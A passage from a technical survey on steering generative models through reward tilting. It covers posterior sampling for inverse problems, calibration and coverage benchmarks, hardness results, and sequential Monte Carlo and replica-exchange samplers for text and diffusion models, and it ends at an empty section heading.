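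The method needs a reward that is linear or quadratic in the embedding, and a model that generates the embedding or takes a noisy version of it as input. Kandinsky 2.2 generates an embedding and then an image from it, so it needed no retraining. In the test, the prompt described a scene, and the model was tilted towards the embedding of a painting. At the best strength, 48% of the images matched both the scene and the painting's style. Averaging the two embeddings, which isn't derived from a target distribution, achieved 89%. The tilted images tended either to keep the scene or to reproduce the painting, and with the noise held fixed, a small change in strength could switch an image from one to the other.

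## Reconstruction from measurements: is the sampled uncertainty right?

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* turns a reward into an imaginary noisy observation. In much of science and medicine, the observation is real. An MRI scanner, a blurry camera or a set of pressure sensors supplies measurements

y = A(x) + noise,

where x is the unknown image or physical field and A describes how the instrument responds to it. The noise is usually Gaussian with a known variance s². Recovering x from y is an inverse problem. Many different x can fit the same y because A discards information. A fast MRI scan, for example, records only some of the image's frequencies.

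If the base model describes plausible images, Bayes' rule tilts it by the likelihood exp(−‖A(x) − y‖²/(2s²)) to give the posterior. The reward is minus half the squared misfit, and the strength β is 1/s². The instrument's noise level s fixes β here, whereas a user who wants prettier pictures can choose it by taste.

The spread of the samples also matters more here than in earlier sections. If fifty reconstructions from one scan all show the same small lesion, a doctor may conclude the lesion is real. That conclusion is justified only if the samples vary as much as the posterior does.

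One option is to train a network that takes y as an input. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) note in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* that such networks typically perform worse when the measurement conditions change. Many researchers therefore keep one base model and add the likelihood during sampling, which requires the look-ahead function h.

### Evaluating the likelihood at the average image

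Here h(xₜ) is the likelihood averaged over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy image xₜ. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), introduced by Chung and colleagues, instead uses a plug-in estimate, evaluating the likelihood once, at the average of those clean images. The denoiser already computes this average, so the method takes little computation. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing the whole distribution of possible clean images with a single point.

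The error is easy to calculate when x is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior and y measures it directly with noise variance 0.1. When signal and noise each make up half the variance of xₜ, x still has variance 0.5 given xₜ. The measurement differs from the predicted average of x because of both the instrument's noise and this remaining uncertainty, so the correct likelihood has variance 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. DPS uses 0.1, so at this noise level it pulls the sample towards the measurement six times too strongly.

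As with one-guess reward guidance, this distorts the final distribution. Solving the sampling equations for infinitely small steps gives these results:

| Sampler | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval contains the true x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.91 y | 0.30 | 90% |
| DPS, fresh noise at each step | 1.00 y | 0.22 | 76% |
| DPS, deterministic | 1.16 y | 0.007 | 2% |

The exact posterior mean lies slightly below y because the prior favours values near zero. DPS with fresh noise produces samples that are barely affected by the prior and vary too little. The deterministic version overshoots and returns nearly the same value every time.

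In this example, adding the remaining variance to s² makes the sampler exact, and Dandapanthula and Boffi's reward damping amounts to the same correction. Some other methods replace the single point with a Gaussian that has the same variance in every direction. Chang and colleagues point out that this still leaves a bias in general, because the possible clean images rarely follow such a distribution.

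Many implementations multiply the pull by an adjustable guidance weight, but no constant weight corrects both the mean and the variance. With fresh noise at each step, a weight of 0.24 gives the correct mean but a variance of 0.21 instead of 0.09. A weight of 0.55 gives the correct variance but puts the mean almost exactly at y.

### Coverage against exact samples

A sampler is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is right. One way to check this is to measure coverage. We use the samples to build a region that should contain the true signal 90% of the time, repeat this for many simulated signals, and count how often the region does contain it.

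Zach and colleagues ran this test on artificial signals for which they could sample the posterior almost exactly. Each signal has 64 values, and the jumps between neighbouring values are independent random numbers. They used six jump distributions and four kinds of measurement: noisy, blurred, missing about 60% of the values, and missing many frequencies.

They drew the reference samples with Gibbs sampling, which updates groups of variables in turn, drawing each group from its exact distribution given the others. They added auxiliary variables to make each draw easy. For every measurement, they discarded the first 100,000 iterations and kept the next 200,000.

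They also used Gibbs sampling inside the diffusion samplers. At each of 1,000 noise levels, they drew 300 possible clean signals given the noisy one and used the average in place of the trained denoiser's output. This nearly perfect "oracle" denoiser removes the errors of the learned base model, so the remaining error comes mainly from how the sampler handles the measurement.

The comparison also includes DiffPIR and DPnP. DiffPIR moves the average clean signal towards one that fits the measurements, then adds noise again. DPnP draws a possible clean signal instead of taking the average, then draws a nearby signal that fits the measurements, and repeats. The table shows coverage with the oracle denoiser, where the correct coverage is 0.90.

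| Measurement and jumps | Gibbs reference | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Blurred, Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Missing values, Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Blurred, Laplace | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Blurred, some jumps exactly zero | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Blurred, very heavy-tailed | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

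Zach and colleagues conclude that none of the three algorithms is calibrated. For the Gaussian signals, DPS and DiffPIR also score zero with the trained denoiser, so better training would not help. Their reconstructions do not look bad, however, and on blurred Gaussian signals the average of the DPS samples has a squared error only about 3% above the minimum possible.

The coverage test ranks a sampler's 50 outputs by their density under the true posterior and counts the true signal as covered if its density is at least that of the 45th output. Samples that crowd around the peak therefore give low coverage. A coverage of 1 is no better, since a sampler that always returned an absurd signal would also score 1. In the rows with zero jumps, DPS and DiffPIR probably score 1 because their outputs almost never contain jumps of exactly zero, which makes those outputs very unlikely under the true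 posterior.

The test is also strict because it checks all 64 values together. If we repeat the earlier one-number example 64 times independently, the joint coverage of DPS with fresh noise is about 12%, although each separate interval covers the truth 76% of the time. Coverage near zero can therefore come from a moderate error in each value.

Zach and colleagues tuned each algorithm with the trained denoiser to minimise squared error, not to improve coverage, and kept the same settings for the oracle. The choice of settings matters a great deal for the very heavy-tailed signals. DiffPIR's coverage of 0.92 looks nearly perfect there, but its squared error was typically about 250 times the minimum. A quick adjustment by hand reduced the error far below that.

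Another check, simulation-based calibration, needs simulated signals but no exact posterior samples. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (Guo, Deng and Grover, 2026) uses it to rank a true signal among a model's samples by a summary such as overall size. Over many repetitions, the true signal should take each rank equally often. A bad sampler can still pass this check, for example by ignoring the measurements and drawing from the base model.

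The test is applied to the part of the signal that the instrument cannot measure. For a linear instrument, the signal x splits into a part that affects the measurement y and a part that the instrument's matrix A maps to zero. Better measurements reduce the uncertainty about the measured part, but the unmeasured part would remain uncertain even if we knew the measured part exactly. A model should reproduce that uncertainty instead of shrinking it. In a Gaussian example with 64 unmeasured values, a trained diffusion model's variance averaged 98.5% of the correct variance.

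### Four physical problems

Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compare eight solvers on more realistic problems:

- finding the permeability of a porous material from a few pressure readings (Darcy flow)
- finding the source of a field from a few measurements of its potential (Poisson)
- mapping underground rock from wells that monitor stored carbon dioxide
- inferring the density of two cloudy layers from low-resolution images of the light they reflect or transmit

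To build most of the reference posteriors, they draw many candidates from the prior, simulate the measurements for each, and weight the candidates by likelihood. They keep 100 candidates that fit the data closely enough.

The table gives errors in the posterior mean and in the standard deviation at each point, both relative to the size of the reference. A solver that always returned the same field would have a standard deviation error of 1. FunDPS and DDIS are guided diffusion samplers designed for continuous physical fields. ES-MDA is an older method from reservoir engineering, and MC dropout varies its predictions by randomly switching off parts of a neural network.

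| Problem | FunDPS: mean, spread | DDIS: mean, spread | ES-MDA: mean, spread | MC dropout: mean, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 0.08, 0.44 | 0.06, 0.41 | 0.45, 1.75 | 0.20, 0.95 |
| Poisson | 0.47, 0.59 | 0.14, 0.31 | 1.09, 5.67 | 0.35, 0.88 |
| Carbon storage | 0.14, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.43 | 0.25, 1.09 | 0.26, 0.89 |
| Cloudy layers | 0.16, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.85 |

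No solver gets the spread right on any problem, and the best solver varies from problem to problem. A reference of 100 samples is noisy, but if the samples had equal weights, this noise would contribute an error of only about 0.07 to the standard deviation. On the cloudy layers, MC dropout has a slightly smaller mean error than FunDPS but nearly three times the error in spread, and its samples look too smooth. Error maps for Darcy flow and Poisson show that both FunDPS and DDIS mostly underestimate the uncertainty.

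Yao and colleagues also varied the measurement noise in the Poisson problem and searched for the best guidance weight for FunDPS. The best weight generally rose as the noise fell, as the Gaussian likelihood predicts. But at a given noise level, the weight that gave the best mean differed from the one that gave the best spread. The one-number example has the same conflict, so this conflict can arise even with a perfect base model.

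In another Poisson experiment, the base model of a related solver, Fun-DDPS, was trained on a wider range of source fields. The error against a single reference field fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the error in spread rose from 0.32 to 0.37 and a measure of the distance between whole distributions rose from 0.27 to 0.37. The change would therefore look like an improvement on a benchmark that scored only single reconstructions.

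### A test that needs no reference samples

For a real scan, nobody has exact posterior samples or the true image. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore test samples against the posterior's score, which they can compute without the normaliser. For a linear instrument, the score is

Aᵀ(y − Ax)/s² + the base model's score at very low noise.

Their test uses Stein's identity. For samples from a distribution on the line and any smooth function f that does not grow too fast, the average of score(x) · f(x) + f′(x) is zero. For a standard Gaussian the score is −x, so with f(x) = x the expression becomes 1 − x², which averages to zero if the samples have mean zero and variance 1. Samples with mean zero and variance 0.5 give an average of 0.5 and fail the test.

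The kernel Stein discrepancy is the largest violation over a family of functions f. The family is defined by a kernel, which measures how similar two samples are. This lets the largest violation be computed from an average over pairs of samples, without searching for the worst f. With a suitable kernel and unlimited samples, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions match.

Qiu and colleagues first tried the test on a 16-dimensional problem with a known posterior, using 500 samples per solver. They then drew 50 reconstructions per solver from a knee MRI scan with one eighth of the usual data, and from a CT scan with 20 views. The first number in each table entry is the root-mean-square error for the 16-dimensional problem and PSNR for the scans. PSNR measures accuracy in decibels, and higher is better. The second number is the discrepancy, which can be compared only within a column.

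| Solver | Known posterior: error, discrepancy | MRI: PSNR, discrepancy | CT: PSNR, discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 1.04, 0.64 | 30.4, 4.9 | 28.2, 11 |
| DPS | 1.14, 0.74 | 27.8, 41 | 31.5, 2,212 |
| RED-Diff | 1.11, 1.57 | 32.7, 2.8 | 31.3, 84 |
| DiffPIR | 1.20, 0.50 | 24.3, 95 | 22.0, 2,904 |
| Exact samples | 1.13, 0.35 | – | – |

DPS is the most accurate solver on the CT scan, but its discrepancy is 200 times that of DAPS. In the known problem, DAPS and RED-Diff have smaller errors than exact samples, despite larger discrepancies. An exact posterior sample has, on average, twice the squared error of the posterior mean, so a solver can reduce its error by producing samples that vary too little.

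When Qiu and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the measurement noise in the known problem from 0.2 to 0.5, the discrepancy of DPS fell to 0.25, almost the same as the 0.24 for exact samples. The one-number example suggests that this happened because the remaining uncertainty about x, which DPS leaves out, matters less when the measurement noise is large.

A low discrepancy is weaker evidence than a high one, especially with only 50 samples. Suppose the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 0.0001, and the kernel has height and width 1. Fifty exact samples then typically have a discrepancy of around 14, because the score is very steep and their average differs slightly from the posterior mean. Fifty copies of the posterior mean have a discrepancy of 1, and the exact sampler would need about 10,000 samples to match that. This weakness of the discrepancy may explain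 why RED-Diff has the lowest value on the MRI scan even though it fitted the known posterior badly.

The test is also poor at detecting wrong proportions between well-separated clusters, because the score inside one cluster hardly depends on how much probability the other has. It requires the noise level and assumes the learned base model is correct, so a solver can pass and still give misleading uncertainty about a patient whose anatomy the base model represents badly.

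### Which tilts can be sampled efficiently?

Some of these errors may be unavoidable with a reasonable amount of computation. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, by Gupta and colleagues, uses one-way functions to construct cases where posterior sampling is intractable, even for linear measurements with Gaussian noise. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does.

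Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, ask which simple rewards cause the difficulty. They assume bounded data and exact scores at every noise level.

| Reward | Effect | Efficient sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, v·x | favours one direction | always possible |
| −(w·x)² | imposes one measurement | hard if the weights in w can be enormous |
| General quadratic penalty | imposes many measurements | hard |
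| Sum of a few squares | favours extreme values in a few directions | possible |
| Sum of many squares | favours extreme values in many directions | hard |

Linear rewards are easy because multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential only moves its centre. The score of the tilted noisy data is therefore the base score at a shifted point, plus a constant:

tilted score(xₜ) = v/aₜ + base score(xₜ + σₜ²v/aₜ).

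An ordinary diffusion sampler can use this formula without estimating h. But with a learned network, a strong tilt may shift the input to a region with little training data.

Even a single measurement can make sampling hard. For example, a base model might assign random plus or minus signs x to a list w of d whole numbers. The reward −(d + 5)(w·x)² favours signs that make the total zero, which split the list into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 1, 1 and 1, two of the sixteen sign patterns give zero, and the next-best patterns each have a weight of exp(−36), compared with 1 for an equal split. An accurate sampler would almost always return an equal split whenever one exists, and so would solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

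This proof needs numbers that grow exponentially with the length of the list, since splitting small numbers is easy. A measurement problem of this kind would require an extraordinarily precise instrument. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a method whose running time grows moderately with the size of the weights, though they think such a method is unlikely.

Rewards that favour extremes are easier to sample with when they involve few directions. Since exp(u²/2) is the average of exp(uz) over a standard Gaussian z, tilting by a squared reward gives a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm estimates a weight for each z, draws one z according to those weights, and samples from the corresponding linear tilt. The grid of z values it has to search grows exponentially with the number of directions.

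Samplers with guarantees avoid the hard cases by making extra assumptions or guaranteeing less about the samples. Moitra and colleagues describe three earlier approaches. Bruna and Han require sufficiently small measurement noise, which brings the posterior closer to a single smooth peak. Xun, Gupta and Price allow any linear instrument and noise level but require the base distribution to be locally log-concave, which roughly means that it has no separate peaks at small scales. Parulekar and colleagues make neither assumption, but they don't guarantee that the samples are close to the posterior in the usual distances.

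Chang and colleagues replace the DPS approximation with a nested simulation. At each noise level, they run Langevin dynamics to draw clean signals that fit both xₜ and y, and average them. Tweedie's identity then turns this average into the posterior score. They prove a bound on the distance to the posterior that holds even when the posterior has several peaks. The bound depends on how accurate the learned score is and how strongly the measurements disagree with the base model. Given the hardness results, the bound cannot guarantee accurate samples with a reasonable amount of computation for every problem.

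## Weighted populations of partial samples

Most of the guided samplers in earlier sections replace the look-ahead function h with an estimate ĥ and leave the resulting error in the outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the same estimates but corrects for their error. It builds several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and keeps a weight for each. If the estimate is poor, the sampler needs more particles, but it still converges to the target as their number grows.

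Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, used the method to fill gaps in text, enforce syntax and combine prompts. They report that it takes about as much computation as beam search, which also extends several texts at once but keeps only the most probable ones.

### Propose, weight, resample

For text, each round of SMC with N particles has three steps:

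1. Extend every partial text s by a token v drawn from a proposal q(v | s), which can be the base model or a guided version of it.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by [p(v | s) / q(v | s)] · [ĥ(sv) / ĥ(s)]. Once a text is finished, use its true weight w(x) in place of ĥ.
3. If the weights have become uneven, draw N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal.

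When every text is finished, the sampler returns one with probability proportional to its weight. If we multiply the weights along a text, the intermediate values of ĥ cancel and leave p(x) · w(x) / q(x), up to a constant. The guide therefore affects which beginnings survive, but not the distribution the sampler approaches as the population grows.

In the four-output example from the first section, the true h after token B is 3.886. Suppose the guide instead uses 3.49, which comes from averaging the reward before exponentiating it. In a large population, 47% of the particles then begin with B after the first round, instead of 49%. In the second round, B1 gets a weight of 2.718/3.49 = 0.78 and B2 gets 7.389/3.49 = 2.12. Their average under the base model is 1.11, which is just enough to bring B's share back to 49%.

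A small population may not recover from an error in the guide. Suppose the guide badly underrates B and assigns it 0.5. With ten particles and the base model as proposal, no particle beginning with B survives the first resampling in 39% of runs, and later weights cannot bring one back. With the exact h as guide, this still happens in 12% of runs, mostly because the base model never proposed B. If the proposal also uses the exact h, it draws B with probability 0.49 and the figure falls to 0.1%.

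For any number of particles, the product of the average weights from all the rounds is an unbiased estimate of the normaliser Z. However, a single returned output is biased towards the proposal. With one particle, the weights have no effect, so the sampler returns a draw from its proposal. In general, it returns x with probability p(x) · w(x) · E[1/Ẑ], where Ẑ is the estimate of Z from a population that includes x. Soft best-of-n follows the same formula and has the same bias.

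### Why resample before the end

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of particles, is the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with variance s², this fraction is exp(−s²), which is 0.37 at s = 1, 0.018 at s = 2 and about 0.0001 at s = 3.

The variance of the log-weight usually grows with the length of the text. Suppose each token independently adds 0.01 to it. A text of 900 tokens then has s = 3, and if we weight 100 finished texts, the standard deviation of the estimate of Z is nine times Z itself. If we resample after every 100 tokens, each stretch has s = 1, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.41 times Z. The squared error grows exponentially with the number of stretches if we don't resample, but only roughly in proportion to that number if we do. This calculation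 assumes that the weights in one stretch don't depend on earlier choices. When an early choice determines success much later, as the choice of proof strategy might, resampling helps only if the guide gives higher scores to beginnings that are likely to succeed.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* trains the guide, which it calls a twist function. Its contrastive method raises ĥ on beginnings of approximate samples from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current guided model produces. The trained guide can also be used in the proposal. Drawing tokens in proportion to p(v | s) · ĥ(sv) minimises the variance of each step's weight because, given s, the weight is then the same whichever token is drawn.

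### Bounding Z from both sides

The same estimates of Z can show how far any control is from its target. For a control with distribution q over complete texts,

KL(q‖π) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x) − log w(x)] + log Z

KL(π‖q) = E_π[log p(x) + log w(x) − log q(x)] − log Z.

Only log Z is hard to compute. SMC's estimate Ẑ is unbiased, and the average log of an unbiased estimate is never above the log of the true value, so averaging log Ẑ gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, one particle is set to an exact sample from the target and kept through every resampling step, while the others run as usual. The average of 1/Ẑ is then exactly 1/Z, so the average of log Ẑ is at least log Z.

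In the four-output example, log Z is 0.456. With one particle drawn from the base model, the lower bound on log Z is the base model's mean reward, 0.25, and the upper bound is the target's mean reward, 0.73. The gap of 0.48 is the sum of the two KL divergences between the base model and the target, one in each direction. With more particles, the gap is at least the sum of the two divergences between the sampler's output and the target. With 100 weighted draws, both bounds are within about 0.005 of log Z.

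Both directions matter because KL(q‖π) can stay small when a control misses a whole group of good outputs, while KL(π‖q) becomes large. The paper proposes using the pair to test whether models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, have lost such groups. The test needs an exact sample from the target, which rejection sampling can supply for an easy target but may take too long to find for a rare one. Without the upper bound, a sampler that never finds the best outputs can give a stable estimate of Z that is far too low.

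### Grammar, test cases and other checks on text

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use grammar masking as the proposal and undo its distortion by reweighting the particles. At each step, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which it has already computed for the mask.

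In the example with 17 valid strings, half the masked particles start with 0. Each later step halves the weight of those particles, so their share in a large population falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, the correct value.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow for a mask, which has to test every token in the vocabulary. Each particle requires only one test, on the text it has produced. Loula and colleagues use this to run partial programs on test cases or to simulate a robot's plan. A check on unfinished text can be a poor predictor without biasing the limit, but it must return zero only if no continuation can succeed. Otherwise the sampler permanently discards valid outputs.

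The tests covered writing Python code for data science, writing database queries, inferring an agent's goal and designing molecules. The method let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size. It also outperformed methods that apply the constraints only to finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. Removing the correction for masking, the slow checks or the resampling lowered accuracy.

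These results bear on whether sampling closer to the target produces better answers. Loula and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from each method's outputs to the target and found that the most accurate methods were also the closest. The slow checks are weak evidence that closeness helps, because a program that has to pass a test is more likely to be correct however it was sampled. The other two parts are better evidence because they use no extra information about correctness. But resampling also works as a search for promising texts, and Talwar and colleagues found that plain selection with resampling performed nearly as well as a particle method on mathematics problems.

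The sampler in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) proposes each token by drawing one, checking it against the constraint, and drawing again if it fails, so it doesn't have to check the whole vocabulary. It also computes a weight that corrects these token-by-token choices towards the target distribution over whole texts. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained models. If the model already gives the allowed tokens 95% of the probability, the first draw usually passes, so stronger models need fewer checks. The paper reports that the method needs orders of magnitude fewer checks than masking and is more accurate than existing methods, even with fewer particles and smaller models.

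### How good must the guide be?

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a guide ĥ by its Bellman error ε, the largest relative gap between ĥ and the average of its values one step later. This gap is zero for the exact h. They prove that after T steps, the distribution of a single guided sample, without weights, is within total variation distance 2Tε of the target.

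Small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and the guide's estimate is the same for both. Over the next 100 steps, the estimate rises by 1% per step after A and falls by 1% per step after B, regardless of which tokens follow. The final weights are 2.70 and 0.37, so the target gives A a probability of 88%. A guided sampler without weights still chooses A half the time, because each change applies equally to all the tokens it can choose next. Weighting corrects this and still leaves an effective sample size of 63% of the particles.

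For SMC with the base model as proposal, Zhu and Lu prove that a distance of at most δ is guaranteed by

N ≥ L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which ĥ can change in one step. If ε is about 1/T, the power of 1 + ε stays bounded and the number of particles grows only in proportion to T. The constants are still enormous. For T = 100, L = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for about 12 million particles, although the example with A and B needs far fewer. The theorem also doesn't cover hard constraints, where ĥ can drop to zero and L is infinite.

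The exponential dependence on ε is unavoidable in the worst case. Zhu and Lu prove that, for any sampler that can only draw continuations from the base model and query the guide for values, the time needed for even moderate accuracy can grow like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Over 100 steps, that factor is about 2 at ε = 0.01 and 575 at ε = 0.1. If L is the only bound on the guide's error, the growth is L^(2T/3), which exceeds 10²⁰ for L = 2 over the same 100 steps.

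A Markov chain can be a better choice when high accuracy matters. Zhu and Lu generate complete guided texts one after another and accept or reject each with a Metropolis–Hastings rule. With ε near 1/T, the number of texts required grows with log(1/δ), whereas the particle bound grows with 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the number of texts by about three and the particle bound by a hundred.

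### Weighted diffusion samplers

In a diffusion model, each particle is a noisy image and each round removes some noise. The weight has the same form as for text:

[p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)] · [ĥ(xₜ₋₁) / ĥ(xₜ)],

where p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) is the base sampler's own step. The starting noise also gets a weight, equal to ĥ there.

The twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets ĥ to exp(β r) at the average clean image and pushes each step along the gradient of log ĥ. This is nearly the same plug-in guidance that overshot in the Gaussian example, but the weights now correct the overshoot. Feynman–Kac steering, from Singhal and colleagues, leaves the base sampler's steps unchanged, so the ratio p/q is 1 and the weights depend only on the change in ĥ. It needs no gradients and works with any reward that a program can evaluate. In their comparison, Yu and colleagues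 class both methods as exact in the limit of many particles, relative to the base sampler's actual output distribution.

Gradients make a difference when the sampler takes many small steps. Yu and colleagues show that as the steps get smaller, using gradients makes the variance of the total log-weight approach zero, if resampling keeps pace with the steps. The variance does not approach zero without gradients. With either method, the sampler must add fresh noise after resampling, because identical copies would stay identical if they followed a deterministic path.

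Feynman–Kac correctors use different intermediate targets. They tilt the noisy densities directly, for example to pₜ(x | c)^γ · pₜ(x)^(1−γ) for classifier-free guidance, and compute weights that correct for the difference between these densities and the ones the guided sampler follows. At zero noise, the intermediate target becomes the distribution that guidance is claimed to sample from. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Hasan, Ohanesian et al., 2026) derives the weights for models that generate by filling in masked tokens.

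Their method covers power tilts, products of several models, and reward tilts. For a power tilt with exponent α, the sampler raises the ratios between token and mask probabilities to the power α. The log-weight changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the sharpened ratios minus the sum of the original ones. This shifts weight from partial texts with many plausible next tokens to those whose next tokens are nearly certain, as in Azizi and colleagues' particle method for ordinary language models. The network already provides these sums, so power tilts and products need no extra evaluations. Reward tilts also need the reward of each possible next state, which can take a lot of computation.

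Lee, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, correct guidance by comparing whole paths. If P(path) is the probability of everything a particle has done so far, its weight is

[P_base(path) / P_guided(path)] · [P_conditional(path) / P_base(path)]^γ.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the second bracket is proportional to the probability of the label given the particle's current state, so the weight leads to the claimed target without a separate classifier. This is exact only if the conditional and unconditional models are consistent with each other, and two learned networks may not be.

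They tested it on two-token distributions, where they could calculate the target. The table gives the KL divergence of the samples from the target, averaged over 30 targets with 50,000 samples each.

| Values per token | Guidance alone | Guidance with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 6.69 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 12.91 | 5.95 |

The weights help on average at every size. The large numbers in the last row are hard to interpret because 200 values per token give 40,000 possible outputs, and even 50,000 exact samples could miss many of them.

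### Trying several next steps for each particle

With only a few particles, most proposals from the base model may be useless. Nested SMC tries M candidate next steps for every particle, weights them by ĥ and keeps one with probability proportional to its weight. The average weight of the M candidates becomes the particle's weight, which keeps the method unbiased in the limit. A fully adapted version calculates these averages before resampling, so copies of the same particle can take different candidates.

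*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) reports an error in an earlier sampler from a tutorial by Uehara and colleagues. That sampler multiplied weights by ĥ(xₜ₋₁) without dividing by ĥ(xₜ), so the intermediate values do not cancel. As a result, it counts the estimated reward again at every noise level, and using more particles does not remove this bias.

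They compared the methods by steering a small diffusion language model towards toxic text, a common stress test. At β = 10, the percentages of toxic texts were:

| Method | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|
| SMC with base-model proposals | 25% | 57% |
| Nested SMC, 8 candidates | 39% | 70% |
| Fully adapted nested SMC, 8 candidates | 40% | 68% |

The unsteered model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time, and best-of-n with compute matched to four particles reached 2.2%. Each figure comes from 150 texts, too few to distinguish the two nested versions here. But when the reward depended on the last 300 tokens, the fully adapted version reached 47%, compared with 30% for plain nested SMC and 29% for ordinary SMC.

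Ordinary SMC with eight particles did better than either nested method with four, so doubling the particles helped more than nesting. The comparison counts only evaluations of the diffusion model, but with eight candidates per particle, the nested methods call the reward model, which is also a transformer, eight times as often.

All these samplers probably remain far from the exact tilt. The reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to "toxic", so at β = 10 each text is weighted by that probability to the tenth power. A text rated 50% toxic has less than a thousandth of the weight of one rated 100%. The exact tilt would therefore produce mostly toxic text, unless the classifier is undecided about much of the base model's text.

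### Copies that crowd out variety

Resampling removes variety even when the guide is perfect. Even with N equal weights, drawing with replacement loses about a third of the particles in each round. After roughly 2N rounds, all the survivors descend from one particle, and uneven weights speed this up. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues resampled at each of 50 steps, with four or eight particles, so nearly all the texts in a run must have shared an ancestor for much of the process. Copies of a particle inherit its earlier choices and can differ only in what they add later.

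As with Azizi and colleagues' sampler, this matters mainly to a user who takes several outputs from the same run. The loss is smaller if the sampler resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, or if it resamples only part of the population, as Lee and colleagues try.

Replica exchange replaces the single pass of a population with a set of Markov chains, one for each noise level. It repeatedly proposes swapping states between neighbouring levels, and the chain at zero noise supplies the outputs. A swap denoises the state that moves down a level, but the state that moves up would have to go through the sampler's steps in reverse, which nobody can do exactly. An earlier method, CREPE, moves states up by adding noise, which is correct only if the sampler perfectly reverses the noising process.

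Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in ENCORE by storing the whole denoising path that led to each state. To move a state up one level, the sampler deletes the last step of its path. The unknown densities cancel in the acceptance rule, leaving only the change in ĥ and the ratio of base to guided step probabilities. In a one-dimensional test with altered sampler noise, ENCORE's Wasserstein distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.650 for CREPE. (This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

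A good guide saves time here too, because it lowers the barrier Λ, which Yu and colleagues define as a measure of how far the guided sampler is from the exact one. With about 2Λ well-spaced levels, a fresh start reaches the output level roughly once every 2 + 2Λ iterations. Without gradients, adding levels eventually makes fresh starts arrive less often, because quadrupling the levels halves the failure rate of each exchange but doubles the total number of failures.

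One test used a diffusion model trained on the shapes of a hexapeptide, a small protein fragment, at 800 kelvin. The samplers had to reproduce the distribution of shapes at 600 kelvin, which is the 800 kelvin distribution exponentially tilted by energy. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Energy error | Distance between shapes | Bond-rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.890 | 1.262 | 0.009 |
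| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.196 | 1.193 | 0.001 |
| Feynman–Kac correctors, best version | 0.135 | 1.584 | 0.008 |
| CREPE | 0.337 | 1.288 | 0.004 |
| ENCORE | 0.098 | 1.253 | 0.002 |

ENCORE has the most accurate energies, while Feynman–Kac steering does slightly better on the other two measures. The distance between shapes is a weak measure of control, since the unsteered model scores about the same as ENCORE. Yu and colleagues ran each sampler once for this table, so the results may vary more than the error bars indicate.

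The loss of variety is clearest in an image test that tilted a four-step image model towards ImageReward and drew 32 images per prompt. ENCORE with 16 chains reached about the same reward as Feynman–Kac steering, but scored 3.3 on an estimate of the number of distinct images, compared with 1.5 for steering. Exact samples were unavailable, so the test cannot show which level of variety is correct. ENCORE also has to store paths, which takes memory that grows with the square of the number of levels.

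### Better starting noise

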